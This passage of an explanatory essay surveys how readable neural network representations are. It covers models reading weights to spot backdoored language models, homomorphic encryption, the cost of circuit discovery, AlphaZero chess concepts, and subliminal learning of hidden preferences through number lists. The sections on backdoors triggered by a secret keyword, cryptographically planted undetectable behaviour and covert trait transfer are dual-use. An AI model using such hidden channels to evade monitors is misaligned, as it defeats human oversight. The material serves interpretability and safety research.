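The most direct approach is to print a network's weights as text and ask a language model what the network does. Takehi and colleagues started this work in November 2026 with a report that covered three image generators as well as game-playing networks. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), each generator had 23,824 weights, and GPT-6 Astra correctly named the shape that each one draws.

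Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated these tests and added harder ones, in which Astra could not run any code:

| Task for GPT-6 Astra | Correct |
|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 12 of 12 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 9 of 9 |
| Pick the poisoned one of two language models, poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
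| The same, poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Pick the malicious one of two add-ons to a language model | 23 of 32 |

When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights, Astra did no better than chance on the games, so it must have used the weights. But most of the information came from the input layer. Weights from squares where an object never appears barely change during training, like those from the blank border pixels in the digit images. The first layer so becomes a rough map of where each kind of object occurs, and a person can see the same thing in a simple heatmap.

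Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games. Astra worked out the layouts well. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. But it missed most of the rules. It wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and the action that hits a mole as one to avoid.

The language models, which had 190 million weights each, are the more important case. Their poisoning made them write gibberish after a secret keyword. A study of activations would miss this behaviour unless someone happened to try the keyword. Astra often picked the right model, but it never found the keyword or described what the model would do. It relied on a set of rare tokens whose vectors had changed during training, and these probably came from the gibberish rather than the trigger.

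Networks written by a language model are far easier to read than trained ones. Astra wrote a network for the game Breakout in which only 815 of 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models, which could analyse the weights with code but not run the network, each translated it into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This was possible because the network had been written as a set of explicit rules. In a Breakout network trained by trial and error, by contrast, nearly every weight was nonzero.

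Some of the difficulty may lie in doing the arithmetic. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model trained to read weights could simulate tiny transformers only when researchers broke the computation into explicit steps. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write code and run each network up to 50 times. Astra solved all 448 problems whose answers depend only on the weights, such as finding the largest value a network can output, but only 514 of 742 problems that depended on how a network handles real data Astra did not have.

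The 228 failures don't show that the weights lacked the necessary information. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only if they knew of a permitted method that solved the problem. In the cases they examined, Astra relied on false assumptions that it never checked. They also adjusted the tasks' difficulty to find where Astra began to fail, so the percentages are weak evidence about networks in general.

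The image classifiers that Ahmed gave to Claude Opus 5.5 show most clearly that a reader with only the weights can miss what the outputs stand for. From one network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, Claude estimated the correlation between red and green in the images at 0.93 to 0.95 (the true value was 0.932), but it guessed that the classes were real and AI-generated pictures. In the network trained on satellite images, it correctly linked a feature for dark green to output 4, but it called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

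## Can a representation be meaningful and still closed to outside observers?

Claude could have learned what output 4 stood for by looking at the satellite images. That meaning was closed to someone reading only the weights, but almost anyone else could have found it. "Closed" can also mean something stronger, so it helps to distinguish three senses.

A representation is closed *in principle* if everything an observer can inspect fits several contents equally well. In Lässig's terms, *H*(*I*|*R*) then stays above zero however long the observer works. The weights in the two offices are an example for anyone who can't visit the offices. A representation is closed *by cost* if the evidence does settle the content but nobody can afford the computation that would extract it, as with the coded message that Xu and colleagues describe. And it is closed *for lack of a concept* if an observer can pick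 out the state and see what it does, but has no idea in which to express what it represents. (For interpretationists, who deny that any meaning is hidden from an ideal interpreter, all three senses concern only the limits of real observers.)

### Calculating with numbers nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption, the extreme case that Lampinen and colleagues mention, looks like the best candidate for meaning that is closed to outside observers in principle. It allows encrypted data to be added and multiplied, so it can carry out any calculation made up of those operations. Each step produces an encrypted result, and decrypting it gives what the same step would have produced on the unencrypted data.

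A toy version that can only add shows the idea. It uses the digits 0 to 9 and starts again from 0 after 9, so 8 + 5 is 3. To encrypt a digit, its owner adds a secret random digit, called the key.

| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Key | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Encrypted | 1 | 9 | 0 |

A machine without the keys receives 1 and 9, adds them and returns 0. The owner adds the two keys, subtracts their total, 3, from 0 and gets 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

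If every key is random and the owner uses it only once, a 0 in the encrypted text could stand for any of the ten digits with equal probability. The ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, the maximum for one digit, and a faster computer can't reduce it.

Reusing a key reveals much of the content. With the key 6 for every number, the list 3, 4, 8 becomes 9, 0, 4. The steps between neighbouring numbers are still 1 and 4, so only ten lists are possible instead of a thousand, and the ambiguity of the whole list falls from 9.97 bits to 3.32. A fresh key for each number destroys these relations too. A cipher can therefore close the content in principle only if it removes the similarities that Lässig's matching and vec2vec rely on.

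The schemes that can run any calculation give weaker protection. They typically use a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting. The public key and the encrypted data together determine the message, so an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible secret key. The data stay closed to outsiders only because recovering the message would take too much computation.

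Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute with features that have no easily readable format anywhere inside it. They don't suggest that trained networks work this way. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar constraints may push networks towards simpler formats. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for hiding its features, so the extra computation would have no benefit.

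### Whose content is it?

The encrypted 0 probably does not represent 7 *for the machine* that computed it. If the keys had been 9 and 7, the same 1 and 9 would have stood for 2 and 2, and the same 0 for 4, yet the machine would have gone through the same states. Those states are extrinsic representations, like the bits of a JPEG file, because what they stand for depends on keys that someone else holds. The example shows that extrinsic content can be closed even to the system that processes it, but not that a system can have a meaning of its own that outsiders cannot reach.

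But suppose the result has to guide an action, such as steering a cart that should turn left whenever the sum is above 5. The encrypted 0 alone can't determine whether the cart should turn, because it comes up equally often for every sum. Some part of the system has to combine it with the key, and an observer who can inspect the whole system, including any person who holds the key, will find that part.

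One could object that the decrypted number need not appear anywhere. An engineer could merge decryption and decision into a single table for the key 3, which turns the cart left for an encrypted 9, 0, 1 or 2 and right for anything else. An observer who reads the table learns that these four numbers have the same effect, but not that they stand for 6, 7, 8 and 9. With an encrypted 0, up to two bits of ambiguity about the sum therefore remain, but nothing the cart does depends on them. On a theory of content based on use, the 0 means only "turn left", which the observer can learn from the table.

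This argument seems right for small systems. If content affects what a system does, an observer of the whole system can in principle record that effect. The more realistic obstacle is the amount of computation required. The cart's table has only ten entries, but nobody could write out the equivalent table for a large network. Cryptography can even be used to plant a behaviour in a network so that no computationally feasible test will find it.

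### What it costs to find a circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to answer common questions about circuits in ordinary layered networks. It treats every unit as a possible part of a circuit.

The obvious method is to test every set of hidden units. The digit network's 50 hidden units form about 10¹⁵ sets, which would take 13 days to test at a billion per second. With 100 units, the same search would take 40 trillion years. A cleverer method might avoid most of this work, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that many of the questions are NP-hard, as is matching two similarity tables.

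| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which few units are enough to give the right output for one input? | NP-complete |
| Which few units are enough for every possible input? | Harder still |
| Which few units change the output for one input if we remove them? | NP-complete |
| Which few activations, copied from another input, also carry over that input's output? | NP-complete |
| How many small circuits give the right output? | At least as hard as finding one |
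| Which units are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another? | Fast |
| Which units are enough for one input, if the set may be large but must include one unit known to be essential? | Fast |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed answer is easy to check. To check a circuit for one input, a researcher only has to run it once. Checking it for every possible input is much harder. Even if each of the digit network's 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible pictures. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test collection often fail on other inputs.

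The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit at most slightly larger than necessary, or guarantee being right most of the time. Their proof assumes, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

The last question in the table is much easier to answer because it requires only a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one unit needed for it. Researchers can remove units one at a time, in any order, until the output changes, and then put the last unit back. Most of the other remaining units may be superfluous. In a network of 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 tests. A popular program for finding circuits works in much the same way, removing one component at a time if the effect is small. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this is why it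 often returns circuits with unnecessary parts and why its results vary so much with the settings.

Another option is to examine only a small group of suspicious units, which makes a complete search feasible, as it was for Yavuz's 12 neurons.

These are worst-case results. A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its cases are easy. Existing programs solve many practical cases of other NP-complete problems reasonably quickly, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit questions into one of those problems and use these programs. They also accept that trained networks might have structure that makes a good circuit easier to find, such as many redundant circuits. They say the evidence so far is against this, but that evidence consists largely of disappointing results from current search methods, which could fail even if good circuits were easy to find.

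It is also unclear how much the hard questions matter for meaning. Most of them are about finding the *smallest* circuit, which an outsider may not need in order to learn what a network represents. Even the smallest circuit doesn't show what its units represent.

### Chess ideas without names

An observer with unlimited computing power might still lack the concepts to describe a network's content. The best evidence comes from chess, where programs have been stronger than people for decades and human concepts are well documented.

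AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had not been trained on any human games.

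Some of a network's concepts may have no human counterpart. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a chess transformer with 270 million weights. The researchers decoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from early layers but only 50–65% from deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The drop in accuracy is weak evidence for that, because a deeper layer may discard facts about the board that no longer matter for choosing a move.

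Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar concepts directly. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search provides its highest-rated line of play and several lower-rated ones. They then looked for a direction in activation space, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that gives the activations at every step of the highest-rated line a higher score than those at the same step of a lower-rated line. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) and (4, 2) along the highest-rated line and (1, 1) and (2, 2) along a lower-rated one, the direction (1, 0) gives scores of 3 and 4 for the first line and 1 and 2 for the second.

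This method produces many directions, including ones that apply to a single position or match familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them:

- **Another network must be able to learn the concept.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
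- **The concept must fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.** They recorded the network's activations for positions from both kinds of game and tried to rebuild each concept's direction from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate result, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

The second filter measures a difference of degree, so it can't prove that an idea is absent from human chess. But in one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than those from grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857), even though the positions in AlphaZero's games spanned slightly fewer.

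Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
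|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One puzzle shows some of what they learned. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square straight away. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, where a black pawn could attack it, and retreated to the grandmaster's square after the pawn advanced. That advance weakened the black king's defences, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

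The improvement may not come entirely from the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, a player may expect strange moves and look for them. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who always look for surprising moves, but they did not test this. They could have done so with a second group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions, as some of the student networks did.

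If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without having them put into words. Schut and colleagues struggle to verbalize the ideas, and describe one as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A lack of concepts can therefore be temporary, because people can acquire a concept from examples, as children do with most of theirs, and name it later or not at all.

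However, the study couldn't have found a concept that people are unable to learn. It kept only concepts that correspond to a single direction and that a network could learn from a small number of examples. When a grandmaster made no progress, the concept might have been impossible for people to learn, or the grandmaster might equally have needed more than a few puzzles.

### Patterns that only networks notice

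Image classifiers use some patterns that people can't see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT changed photographs so slightly that they looked the same to people, but a trained network classified a dog, for example, as a cat. They labelled the dog "cat", did the same throughout a large collection, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs.

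In a reply the same year, Preetum Nakkiran showed that invisible changes to photographs could fool one network without teaching anything useful to a new network trained on them. Some such changes therefore exploit real patterns in photographs, while others exploit faults in a particular network.

Even the real patterns are closed only in a limited sense. Researchers can't recognize them by looking and have no words for them, but they have every pixel value and can measure exactly how a pattern affects a network's output.

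### A preference hidden in numbers

In Ilyas's experiment, the new network started from its own random weights and could still learn the patterns. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, seems to depend much more on which network is trained on the data.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the standard example. A language model, the teacher, is told "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers, producing numbers such as 654, 823, 571. A second copy of the same model, the student, trains on these lists. Afterwards it often names owls when asked about animals, and mentions them in everyday answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists several models in which researchers have found the effect, including GPT-4o and versions of Qwen and Gemma.

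A smaller experiment with handwritten digits makes the effect easier to analyse. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a version in which the network has 13 outputs and two hidden layers of 256 units each. Ten outputs stand for the digits, and the other three have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits in the usual way, using only the ten digit outputs in training.

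The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did. It is trained only to reproduce the teacher's three spare numbers for each of 60,000 images of noise. It never receives digit images, labels or any of the teacher's ten real outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' student still recognized more than 50% of the digits in the MNIST test set, where guessing would get 10%.

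This is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. As the teacher learned about digits, its hidden layers changed, and the spare outputs changed as a side effect. To reproduce those outputs, the student has to change its own hidden layers, and the easiest way is to change them as the teacher did.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after its step. Let *J* be a table that shows how much each spare output changes, for a given noise picture, when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's spare outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. To reduce the squared difference, gradient descent changes the student's weights by

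$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where η is a small step size. The dot product shows whether this step points the same way as the teacher's:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. If Δ was a gradient step that reduced the teacher's error on digits, δ also reduces the student's error or leaves it unchanged. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses similar algebra to show that when the dot product is positive, a small enough step also brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. The argument doesn't depend on the content of the pictures, so they can be noise.

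A network with one hidden unit shows what the starting weights contribute. The hidden unit multiplies the input by *w*. The real output equals the hidden activation, and the spare output is *q* times that activation. The teacher and student both start with *w* = 1 and *q* = −2, and we keep *q* fixed. Training on the real task moves the teacher's *w* to 1.2. For the input 0.5, the teacher's spare output is now −2 × 1.2 × 0.5 = −1.2, while the student's is still −1. To match it, the student has to raise its own *w* to 1.2, which gives it the teacher's real output for every input.

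Suppose instead that the student starts with *q* = 2. Its spare output is 1, and it can reach −1.2 only by moving *w* from 1 to −1.2, which gives its real output the wrong sign for every input. The student can use the number −1.2 to learn what the teacher learned only if it has the same *q*, much as the encrypted digits made sense only with the right key.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments. It assumes that the teacher and student stay close together, and it guarantees the direction of the student's step but not its size. If *J*Δ is zero, the student learns nothing. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the analysis to many steps, where the exact guarantee no longer holds but part of the alignment remains. They also explain that more spare outputs help because each one lets the student detect another kind of change in the hidden layers, and that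 noise works better than real pictures because it activates the hidden layers more broadly.

The theorem also doesn't prove that transfer requires the same starting weights. If the starting weights differ, the student has a different table *J*, the squared length disappears from the formula, and the student's step may point in any direction. In the digit experiment, Li and colleagues found that shared starting weights were necessary. Cloud and colleagues tried to pass a preference between unrelated language models and failed, which suggested the same.

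### Do the starting weights have to match?

For language models, the answer is now no. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia models to prefer a particular animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained other models, called students, on those lists. Control students trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and how much its probability exceeded a matching control's in those runs.

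| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is much weaker between models with different starting weights, but even the result in the last row is well above chance. The preference also passed between models of different sizes and architectures. In a second family, OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language skills, so they may overstate how much transfer would happen in normal use.

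Transfer between different models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its numbers. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the preference is less hidden with this method, because the student could still learn the probability the teacher gave to the word "bear", even though the training text mentioned no animals. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the comparison, transfer dropped sharply.

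Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that a student language model learns to add a fixed vector to its activations, as researchers do when they steer a model. That explanation failed for digits, where a student that could change only the constants added to each unit's sum stayed near 10% accuracy.

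The lists of numbers are more readable than they look. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These artificial lists passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers among a larger model's answers, most of the effect disappeared. So at least in Pythia, much of the signal is a table of frequencies that anyone could compile. But someone who compared that table with one from an unbiased model would see only that some numbers had become more common, with nothing to suggest a preference for an animal.

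During their original training, models acquire the ability to pick up the preference from the numbers. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of that training. Early students learned little even from late teachers, and some versions of a model were better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one.

An outsider with a copy of the student's original model can train it on the suspicious numbers, then ask it questions and compare its answers with those of a copy not trained on the numbers. This would reveal the preference for owls without any understanding of how the numbers encode it, provided that the questions covered animals.
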